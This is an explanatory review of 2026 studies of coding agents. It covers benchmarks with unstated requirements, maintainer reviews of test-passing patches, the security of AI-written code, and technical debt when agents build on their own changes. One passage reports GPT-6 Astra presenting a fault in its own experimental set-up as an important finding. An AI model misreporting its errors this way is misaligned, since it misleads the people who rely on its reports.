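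Extra blockers lower scores even when an agent is just as good at clearing each one. If a score is the chance of clearing every blocker, and blockers are independent and equally hard, then 43% more of them turns a chance of p into p^1.43. By this rough estimate, Opus 5.5 would score 42%, GPT-6 Astra 41% and Kimi K3 31%. The two leaders scored slightly higher than this, so the number of blockers alone could explain their drop. Kimi K3 scored much lower, at 17.7%, so something else about the new tasks must have hurt it. That could be the unstated requirements or the larger changes, but the published scores do not separate the two.

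Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how such agents are measured. It also keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data. This guards against the memorised answers that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the maintainers' criteria are fair. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside review of the earlier version, gives the verdict "Not enough info". Different criteria could change the ranking of the leading models. The broader result, that the best of the eight models gets less than half the available score, is less likely to be an accident, and tests by other groups support it.

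### Private code and office work

Open-source projects do much of their work in public, so an agent may have seen discussions of a project's habits during training. A company's internal rules are usually private. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses private code licensed from companies. Agents were given tasks like those the companies' engineers work on, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and migrating customers. They had to follow each company's own rules and coding conventions, often across several connected programs.

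Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code did best of the eight combinations of model and harness, completing 38.8% of its attempts. The 640 scored runs covered only ten tasks. If Specific Labs divided the runs evenly, each combination attempted each task eight times, and 38.8% would be 31 successes out of 80.

Eighty attempts at ten tasks provide less information than attempts at eighty different tasks would. Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that repeated runs of one model on one task usually all succeed or all fail. If that were always true in Real-SWE, the 95% margin of error would be about 30 percentage points, compared with 11 if all the runs were independent. Real-SWE is therefore good evidence that a leading agent fails many tasks of this kind, but poor evidence for any particular success rate. It also doesn't show how many failures came from unstated company rules and how many from the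 difficulty of the programming.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, interactive data tools and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would have. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

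Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the criteria a model meets may be the easy ones. An employee would have had to revise work of this standard.

In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra spoiled otherwise competent work by mistaking its own error for a discovery, which nobody at Epoch would think to warn against in a request. It had to run a small trial on other AI models, and it limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. An experienced researcher would have seen a fault in the set-up and run the trial again, but GPT-6 Astra reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

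Examples did not always make up for missing instructions either. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphics to learn the house style from, but it still produced a chart with too much information. However, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch has now partly automated that step. Leaving out tasks that a model can do makes its average on the test lower than it would be across the whole job.

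Newer models still fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a November test of those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities. Much of this work is not software engineering, and in the October test the leading models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. Epoch's results are therefore better evidence about unstated requirements in general than about agents' ability to write code.

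### When the engineering works and the answer does not

Research questions show the difference between these two abilities more clearly, because an agent can write a working program for an experiment that doesn't answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

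Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when somebody else works on their problem. Still, these researchers knew what the work was for, and code that merely ran did not satisfy them. A test suite could have checked that the experiments ran, but probably not that they were the right experiments.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

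There is stronger evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing. METR's finding that agents rebuild whole programs but do much worse when work needs strategic judgement is consistent with a gap, as are Epoch's results. Showing that the gap is growing would require measuring performance on both kinds of task in the same way over several generations of models. Kwa and colleagues found no such growth when they compared messy and clean tasks, but their comparison stops at early 2025 and programs graded even the messy tasks, so it does not settle whether the gap is growing.

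A software requirement can be easy to test but hard to notice. In the discount-code example, a test can easily verify that phone orders accept the code, but only after somebody has realised that phone orders matter. Once the engineer has turned an unstated requirement into a test, the agent has the kind of task it does best, but finding the requirement can take the engineer more thought than the fix.

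### People also fail on vague requests

People often reply to these results that a human contractor given a one-line request would miss things too, and FrontierCode's history supports this. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the original project's patch, and Cognition says its checks often found subtle cases that the original solutions handled wrongly. In one automated check, an agent found a security hole in a project's code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

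People also work more slowly when they lack background, which helps explain why contractors took so much longer than maintainers on METR's own pull requests. Maintainers know which parts of a program share a bug because they have fixed such bugs before.

The reply is strongest for facts that only the user knows. No contractor could guess that the phone-order screen is about to disappear, so it would be unfair to blame an agent for not knowing. The reply is weaker for the sibling bug, because anyone could find it by searching the repository, and agents can read code much faster than people.

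A fair comparison would give skilled newcomers the same short requests and repositories as the agents, and have maintainers grade both without knowing who wrote what. FrontierCode comes close, but it lacks the human patches that METR included in its maintainer review. Cognition's researchers solved a random selection of the first version's tasks to check that the instructions were clear, but Lu and colleagues don't report how the researchers scored. Without a human score, we can tell from a model's 45.5% on FrontierCode how far it falls short of the maintainers' standard, but not whether a skilled newcomer would do better.

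### Asking instead of guessing

Like a contractor, a coding agent that is unsure can ask, since the loop lets it stop and message the user, but every question interrupts somebody. Whether to ask depends on how likely the agent is to guess wrong and how much time a wrong guess would waste. If answering takes the owner five minutes and a wrong guess would waste two hours, the agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above 5/120, or about 4%. If a mistake would take two minutes to correct, the agent should make the most sensible choice and mention it in its final report. It should not ask about something it could look up, such as whether the project has a function for removing spaces.

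To follow this rule, an agent has to notice that something is missing, which seems to be the hard part. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from SWE-bench Verified issues and let agents question a simulated user, a language model that had the full text. The answers improved the agents' results considerably. But the agents tended to go ahead without asking unless their instructions encouraged questions, and even then they were poor at telling incomplete requests from complete ones. The agents used models of the Claude 3.5 generation, which are far weaker than today's, so the figures no longer describe current agents.

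The newer tests in this area do little to update that result, because they reward agents for working without help. Epoch's models had no human help in October. Cognition describes the ideal agent as one that carries out an informal request without repeated corrections or clarifications, and its thoroughness criteria cover only what the agent could have inferred. That is a sensible way to test how well an agent reads a repository. But on the discount-code task, an agent that stopped to ask whether phone orders mattered would score nothing unless someone was there to answer, while one that guessed correctly could get full marks. To measure whether agents ask useful questions, a benchmark would have to withhold a fact that only the user knows, provide someone to answer, and penalize each interruption.

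## What passing tests does not show

A set of tests is a sample of the behaviour people need from a program. The sample is not random, because it consists of the cases the test author thought of. So when a patch passes 200 tests, it has handled those 200 cases, but nobody can work out from this how often it will fail on others.

### Two patches that pass the same tests

Take the discount-code bug again, and suppose an agent offers two ways to tidy what the customer types:

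```python
def tidy_a(text):
    return text.strip()             # removes spaces at either end

def tidy_b(text):
    return text.replace(" ", "")    # removes every space

for tidy in (tidy_a, tidy_b):
    assert tidy("SAVE10 ") == "SAVE10"    # the reported bug
    assert tidy("SAVE10") == "SAVE10"     # worked before the patch
```

Both versions pass both tests. But if the shop also has a code "SUMMER SALE", the second version changes it to "SUMMERSALE" and the checkout rejects it. Customers who type that code correctly could use it before the patch but not after. One more test would catch this, but only if somebody thinks of a code with a space in the middle. Testing every possible entry is impractical, because even eight characters drawn from capital letters, digits and spaces allow about 3.5 trillion combinations.

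*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a case from Django, a framework for building websites. A patch changes the output of the escape() function but leaves out a necessary change to the code that processes web addresses. The developers' tests check only what escape() returns, so the incomplete patch passes them all.

*Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that a failed test can show that a patch is wrong, but passing doesn't show that it is right. If a benchmark counts every patch as correct until a test refutes it, its score is an upper limit on the share of patches that are correct, and further valid tests can only lower it. Overly strict tests, which OpenAI found in SWE-bench, cause the opposite error by rejecting correct patches.

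Researchers look for cases the tests missed by running a patch and the developers' fix on many new inputs and comparing the results. A difference is not always a fault. If a customer leaves the discount box empty, one version might show an error and the other might do nothing, and the owner may never have said which is right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) therefore separates differences in behaviour from confirmed errors, and a person often has to decide whether a difference is an error.

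### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass

In March 2026, METR published a blind review of patches that had passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Four maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues, mixed with 47 human patches for comparison. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. The agent patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

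The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Most of their objections to the rest must have been small, because on average they judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR treats 68% as the highest acceptance rate that a good set of patches could get from these maintainers, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 34 / 68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

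After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68% itself. That figure comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% margin is about 13 points either way, and a raw 34% could correspond to anything from 42% to 62%. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer made all the decisions. All three projects showed a gap, so the evidence that it exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

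METR ranks the maintainers' reasons for rejection from least to most serious: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the reported problem. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, which the tests had missed.

The problems with the patches changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. With Opus 4, many patches that would have failed the tests under earlier models now passed them and had only quality problems. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

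METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt and no chance to revise after a reviewer's comments. Human contributors usually revise, and those who wrote the 47 human patches may well have done so before the projects merged them. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. They may have recognised some of the old human patches, which would make the agents look worse by comparison. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

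Maintainers also accept human patches more often in their everyday work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that maintainers of five repositories merged 41% of the pull requests that agents opened in the first half of 2025 and 80% of those that humans opened. This is weaker evidence than a blind review because agents and people may have attempted different work, but it comes from real decisions.

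A merge doesn't prove that a patch works either. The same study examined 30 merged agent patches that were supposed to make software faster. Nine produced no significant speedup or made the software slower, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover. For 17 of the 28 patches that came with tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not have detected the problem. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of being fixed later were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same repositories.

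### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. On these issues, its 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR considers both figures rough because few of the issues take long. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects such gaps to close fast, with AI capabilities doubling every three to six months. At that pace, the time horizon judged by maintainers would reach 50 minutes with a model released 8 to 16 months after Sonnet 4.5.

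The closest thing to a repeat of METR's study with 2026 models is Senior SWE-Bench, which uses a panel of AI models as judges in place of maintainers. It measures how often a model's solution is "tasteful" as well as correct. In July, Ehrenberg (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shared first place at 34.7%. On FrontierCode, whose criteria do come from maintainers, the leading model in October scored 45.5%. Both benchmarks use different tasks from METR's, so neither shows how much the gap has narrowed, but even the best models still often produce patches that fall short of a reviewer's standards.

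A useful repeat of METR's study would need new issues. Vals AI, which tests models independently, reports that Claude Opus 5 passes about 97% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI judged about 16% of those tasks to be unfair, so a model that passes nearly all the tasks has probably seen some of the answers. If so, a maintainer might accept its patch because it resembles the fix the project merged years ago.

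### Which problems developers report

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, collected problems that developers themselves had blamed on AI-written code and sorted them into 87 kinds. They used three sources:

- Saved changes on GitHub, the main site for open-source projects, with messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". The researchers read 914 and kept 230.
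- Conversations with ChatGPT that developers had shared on GitHub, in which the model apologised for a mistake. In 299 of these, they found 453 exchanges about a real error in code.
- Interviews with 20 people who use AI coding tools.

The largest group, 39% of the cases, is code that does the wrong thing. In one case, Copilot updated a script to use a newer version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and made up the checksum that the script uses to verify the download. The script would have fetched the right file and then rejected it. In another, a developer asked ChatGPT to extend a program to handle more types of data, and ChatGPT dropped several functions it had correctly written earlier at the developer's request.

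In about a quarter of the cases, the code won't build or run, for instance because it calls a function that doesn't exist. These are the easiest to catch because they show up as soon as someone runs the program. Another 12% make code harder to read or change, and tests do little to catch these. Half of the people interviewed complained of duplicated code, which can pass every test, as the second copy of the space-stripping code would in the discount-code example.

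These percentages are not failure rates, because the researchers did not collect AI-written code that had no such problem. They also found only problems that somebody had noticed and described, so the search would miss a Copilot bug that a developer fixed without mentioning it. In a check of 30 conversations without an apology, only two contained a relevant problem, so the conversations in the main sample went wrong far more often than usual.

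The source also affects which problems appear. The conversations contained 54 cases of an unsuitable algorithm but the saved changes only seven, probably because developers seldom save code whose whole approach is visibly wrong. The catalogue is most useful as a list of things to look for, and it probably includes most of the common kinds of problem. Tufano and colleagues found a new kind about once every six saved changes at the start, but only about once every 220 interview answers at the end.

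Security is not among the catalogue's eight main groups, but that doesn't show that AI-written code is secure. A program with a security hole can work perfectly for its users, who then have nothing to report.

### Code that works and is open to attack

Functional tests check that a program does what its users want, while an attacker looks for other things it can be made to do. Consider a line of Python that records incoming messages in a log:

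```python
f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

Code that copies a user's message into a log can work for every ordinary message. But an attacker can send a message containing a line break followed by text that looks like another entry, and anyone reading the log will see an event that never happened. Safe code removes line breaks before writing the message to the log. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on short programming tasks and found this weakness nearly as often as it could occur in every model family.

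Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested whole coding agents. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one and asked the agent to rewrite it. The 450 tasks involved filling in a function, writing a whole file or rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden functional tests then checked the result, and hidden security tests attacked the running program.

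The six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

One task was to rebuild a feature that imports files in YAML, a text format for data. Kimi K3 read the files with a standard library's default settings, which let an uploaded file specify what kinds of object the program creates. The model wrote its own test program with 33 checks, and found and fixed a bug in how its code handled damaged files. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed all the tests.

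The share of working and secure code, averaged over the six agents, depended on the kind of weakness:

| Weakness | What safe code has to do | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Keep every read and write inside the memory set aside for it | 34.3% |
| Injection | Keep a user's text from running as a command | 23.9% |
| Access control | Check who may perform the action | 18.3% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to contact forbidden addresses for a stranger | 2.4% |
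| Information exposure | Leave private data out of the reply | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that agents do better where careful programming already includes the defence, such as checking the length of a list, and worst where safety depends on an unwritten policy, such as which data a stranger may see.

Part of the problem is that the original prompts did not ask for secure code. When the researchers added one sentence asking for it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2% with almost no loss of functionality. Two other models gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. The sentence is clearly worth including, but more than half the tasks still failed with it, and the two weaknesses at the bottom of the table barely improved.

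Every task comes from a place where a project already had a vulnerability, and the researchers favoured difficult cases, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. The results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working but insecure code was about 64% here but 13% on the tasks that Santos de Moura and colleagues used, which take about ten lines of code. Security tests also check only a sample of cases, so they can make code look safer than it is. Experts who reviewed 100 repairs for *SecProbe* (2026) judged eight incomplete, although those eight had passed its tests.

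Other tests from 2025 and 2026 also found a large gap between working code and secure code. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that attacks in the BaxBench benchmark (2025) broke into around half of the AI-written server programs that worked correctly. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models, in which 83% to 95% of answers were correct but only 24% to 36% were both correct and free of the flaw being tested for. The security company Checkmarx paid for that test but says it had no part in the design or the conclusions.

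Sources differ on how fast security is improving. In each of the seven model families that Santos de Moura and colleagues followed, the newest model wrote more working, secure code than the first. Between 13% and 28% of the code from the newest flagship models worked but was still insecure. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flat pass rate across more than 100 models tested by Veracode, another security company. An average over so many models can hide progress by the best ones. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude and GPT-6 led Veracode's ranking by late October.

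An upgrade can also bring back an old weakness. On one task, earlier models wrote a plain-text search. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treats the search text as a pattern with special symbols, which lets an attacker submit a pattern so slow to match that it ties up the computer.

### How human code compares

People write insecure code too, and direct comparisons differ on who does worse. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for eight kinds of risky code, such as passwords written into the program. He found at least one kind in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of those by people working in repositories that agents also used. Claude Code's rate was higher, at 9.5%, but its pull requests were about eight times as long as the other agents'. People may have given agents simpler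 and safer jobs, which would lower the agents' rates.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared functions written by people with versions that AI models wrote from descriptions of the same functions. Across 787,562 pairs, automatic scanners found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI versions of the Python and Java functions. In C, the human versions had more of the severe memory errors. Most of the models were older, and their functions were about half as long as the human ones. When the researchers tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 of the most error-prone tasks, the scanners found security problems in about a third of its answers.

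Kraishan's result is the most favourable to agents, but the search could only detect risky code that was present, not the absence of a check on who may see a customer's data. The agents tested by Wu and colleagues did worst on policies of that kind. Their benchmark has no human score for comparison. The projects' original code can't provide one, because every task began with a vulnerability that the project already had, so the original would fail every time.

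## What happens when agents build on their own earlier changes

Once a maintainer merges a patch, the next engineer or agent has to work with it. If the patch leaves technical debt, a benchmark that starts every task from the developers' own code won't detect the debt.

The debt can be code that is awkward to extend, like the duplicated space-stripping code in the discount-code example, or an unrepaired fault, like the one in the patch that broke "SUMMER SALE". Better-organised code would prevent the duplication. A team can catch the broken discount code by running its old tests after every change, if one of them covers it.

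### The same task from two starting points

Pan and colleagues built the SWE-Maintain benchmark to measure these two kinds of debt separately. It has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, and each episode consists of three changes that the project's developers made, in their original order. The developers' patches keep all the earlier tests passing, except for a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete, so if any other earlier test fails after an agent's work, the agent's code caused the failure.

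The agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, starting once from code with the developers' earlier patches and once from code with its own. Each attempt is a new session with no memory of the previous ones, and the agent never sees the tests that grade its work. Five coding systems, including Claude Code, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

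Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because on the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction. The loss also grew over the episode, from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

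Users also want earlier features to keep working. When Pan and colleagues required all earlier tests to pass as well, the success rate was 33.6% when the agent started from the developers' code and 19.6% when it started from its own. The best combination completed all three steps cleanly in only 24% of episodes.

Most of this loss came from code that was already faulty when the agent started the new task. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own version was failing tests from an earlier step. Only 1.9% of these attempts ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7% when agents started the same tasks from the developers' code. Some of this gap was inevitable, since nobody told the agents about the old failures or asked them to make repairs. But agents also solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often in these cases, so the old faults made the new work harder.

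In many of these failures, the agent had never got the earlier feature working, so they were not regressions. Across the ten combinations, agents solved only about 43% of the first tasks, so about 57% of the second tasks began with the first request unmet. In 28% of the faulty starting points, the agent had produced no valid change in the previous step. A team with good tests would probably have sent much of this work back before asking for anything else. The 14-point loss applies to agents that carry on without such checks, and a team that runs them should lose less.

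In the remaining third of the pairs, the agent's own code passed all the earlier tests. Pan and colleagues removed the few cases where that code had already solved the next task or where they couldn't check whether it had. In the 619 pairs left, agents met the full standard 57.0% of the time when they started from their own code and 54.3% when they started from the developers'. The 95% confidence interval for this 2.7-point difference runs from −0.5 to 6.1 points.

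Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt consists mainly of failing tests rather than code that is harder to extend. On the new task alone, though, the estimate is a loss of 1.1 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 1.6, so a small loss is still possible. The developers' patches were also small, typically altering 17 lines in one file, and half the projects had fewer than 1,750 lines of Python. Badly organised code is unlikely to cause much trouble over one or two patches of that size.

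### A fault copied into the next change

One episode comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads diffs, which are text files listing the lines that a patch adds and removes. The first task was to add a function that reads a diff from a string of text instead of a file. Python offers at least two ways to go through a string line by line:

```python
list(StringIO("one\ntwo\n"))     # gives ["one\n", "two\n"]
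"one\ntwo\n".splitlines()        # gives ["one", "two"]
```

The developer used StringIO, which lets the library read the string as if it were an open file and keeps the \n that marks the end of each line. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used splitlines(), which drops the \n, and its function failed the hidden tests.

The second task was to let users pass a string directly when they create the library's main object. The agent used StringIO and passed when it started from the developer's code. When it started from its own code, it read the function it had written earlier, used splitlines() again and failed. It also left the first function unchanged, so the library had the same fault in two places.

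The agent solved the second task from the other starting point, so it was evidently capable of it. Maintainers usually want a patch to follow the existing code's conventions, but here doing so led the agent to copy its own mistake. Running the first task's tests would have exposed the mistake before the agent copied it.

Code that passes its tests can also cause trouble. In parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules for automatic jobs, the first task was to support Python 3, which removed the xrange function. The developer defined a replacement that worked throughout the file, while Claude Code changed only the lines that the task exercised. Claude Code's version passed the tests for that task and the next.

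Later code from the project's history used xrange elsewhere in the file. On the third task, the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests because xrange was not defined. The comparison favors the developers' version, since their later code could rely on their own replacement being there. But the same failure could happen on a team where people and agents work on the same file.

### When passing code still causes failures

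Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that building on agent-written code has a downside even when that code passes the existing tests. Their method, CodeThread, turns one benchmark task into two. They took tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and removed the code inside some of each project's functions. An agent rewrote those functions from a written description. It then worked on the benchmark's original issue twice, once with the developers' functions in place and once with its own.

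The researchers kept an agent's functions only if they passed all the tests of existing behaviour and still failed all the tests for the next task. On the tasks shared by all four models, agents did worse with agent-written functions in 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, better in three and equally well in one.

The largest drop among the 16 results was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, but with the results for all models and benchmarks combined, the drop was about five points. GPT-5 dropped by 12.5 points on FeatBench, but that comparison had only 16 tasks, so the difference amounts to two tasks.

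To look for causes, Patel and colleagues examined 454 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded. In 64.3% of them, it was the attempt that started from the developers' functions. The usual measures of the first change's length and complexity did not help predict which attempt succeeded. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors. When it had, the odds that only the attempt on the developers' code succeeded were 1.83 times as high.

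In one example, the developers' function rejected a call that supplied two lists, while the agent's version accepted them and returned a result. After the agent's next patch, which changed a different function, a test that checked for the rejection failed. The tests used to approve the agent's function had evidently not covered that call.

This explanation accounts for only part of the gap. An AI judge traced 54 of 262 failures to a difference between the agent's functions and the developers'. The researchers did not identify the cause of most of the other failures. A person checked 50 of the judge's labels and confirmed 48.

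The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | SWE-Maintain | CodeThread |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 |
| The agent's earlier work | One or two changes from the project's history | Filling in emptied functions |
| Inherited code must | Pass the earlier tasks' tests | Pass existing tests and fail all tests for the next task |
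| Pairs compared | 619 | About 2,560 |
| Attempts per starting point | One | One |
| Difference in success | −1.1 points on the new task, +2.7 if earlier tests must pass too | About −5 points |

The gap between "no measurable loss" and "up to 13.1%" is smaller than it looks, because SWE-Maintain's interval for the new task includes losses of up to 3.8 points. CodeThread's filter may explain some of the remaining difference. It discards any agent-written function that already passes at least one test for the next task, and such functions could have been better starting points than the developers' own. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the filter left only 215 of the 441 eligible tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

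The location of the agent's code could also matter. In CodeThread, the next task depends on functions the agent has just rewritten, so a small difference in behaviour has a good chance of affecting the result. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks are unrelated to the earlier changes. However, Pan and colleagues found that earlier work on functions the next task would need tended to help the agent, so location can't be the whole explanation.

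CodeThread also tested older models, but the two studies have no model in common, so we can't tell how much that matters. Both studies made only one attempt from each starting point, so chance decided some of the pairs. SWE-Maintain's identical first task provides a check on chance, but CodeThread has no similar check. The agent's functions were the better starting point in about 162 of CodeThread's 454 split cases, so any single example is weak evidence.

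Code that fails its tests seems to be the larger danger, though code that passes may still lower the agent's score on the next task by a few points. The error-handling result also suggests that, before an agent starts work, engineers should write tests for the inputs a function should reject. Without these tests, the agent can change which inputs the function rejects without anyone noticing.

### Longer chains of changes

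Real programs usually go through many more than two or three rounds of changes. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark formerly called *EvoClaw*, gives agents 9 to 23 tasks in each of seven open-source projects. Each of the 98 tasks groups related changes from the project's history and becomes available once the agent has finished the tasks it depends on.

Agents scored above 80% when each task started from the developers' code. When they had to build on their own work, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 38.03%. On one project, scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

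A score of 38% doesn't mean that 38% of the program worked. It combines two measures:

recall = fixed / required

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

"Required" is the number of tests for the new features, "fixed" is how many of them now pass, and "broken" is how many old tests have stopped passing. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

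The average task has about 17 tests of new features and 6,218 tests of old behaviour. Suppose an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 62 old ones, or 1%. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 18/80, or 22.5%, so it scores about 37%. A single bug in a widely used function could break that many tests. The program could therefore still mostly work after the drop from 80% to 38%, though perhaps not well enough for a team to release it. The best agent passed every test on 13.37% of the tasks.

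Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but their precision soon stopped improving. Later in the sequence, more of the failures were old ones that nobody had repaired. This agrees with SWE-Maintain's finding that inherited failures are the main problem. Agents that repeatedly edited the same files without running tests did worst, although weaker agents may be more likely to work that way.

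*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents avoid regressions altogether. In each of its 100 tasks, the agents received an old version of a project and had to make it behave like a later version. The project's developers had taken an average of 233 days and 71 saved changes to get from one version to the other. The agents were not observed for that long, and had at most 20 rounds. In each round, one agent read the reports of failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and a second agent changed the code to meet them.

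Most of the 20 models avoided regressions throughout in fewer than 25% of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, exceeded 50%. The standard is demanding because breaking one test in one round fails the whole task. An agent with a 7% chance of breaking something in each round would get through 20 rounds without a regression only about 23% of the time.

The instructions also forbade both agents to run any tests, so the agent writing the code had to finish its changes without finding out whether they had broken anything. In ordinary use, a coding agent can run the tests and fix its mistakes before it reports back. The rates are good evidence that models break things when they work without this feedback, but they probably overstate how often an agent with normal tools would do so. Each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones on the benchmark's main measure.

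### Code that sprawls as it grows

All three of these benchmarks start from a project that people designed. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead writes a program from nothing and then extends it, so it has to deal with its own early decisions. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 steps. In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool that handles only Python at first, and later steps add other languages, more complex search patterns and automatic corrections. An agent that writes the first version around Python alone has to rewrite much of it when the second step adds JavaScript and C++.

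The agent sees a description of each step and some examples but no tests. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. In 14.8% of steps, the best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier steps. It passed the tests of the main requested features in 66.8% of steps, so many of its failures involved less central cases or faults left over from earlier steps.

Newer models have barely improved on this. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 16.33%, or 32 steps, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.29% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 13.27%. The strict scoring may be part of the reason, because one unrepaired fault can make every later step fail. Some hidden tests also cover cases that the agent has to infer from the description, and such tests have proved unfair in other benchmarks.

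Orlanski and colleagues also measure the code itself. Their first measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The second, erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overloaded functions. They give each function a weight:

weight = C × √L

L is the number of lines in the function, and C is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it, which goes up with every "if" or loop. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with C above 10. For example, a function with C = 20 and 100 lines weighs 20 × √100 = 200. If the rest of the program is ten functions, each with C = 2 and 25 lines, they weigh 2 × √25 = 10 each, or 100 together. Erosion is then 200/300, or 67%.

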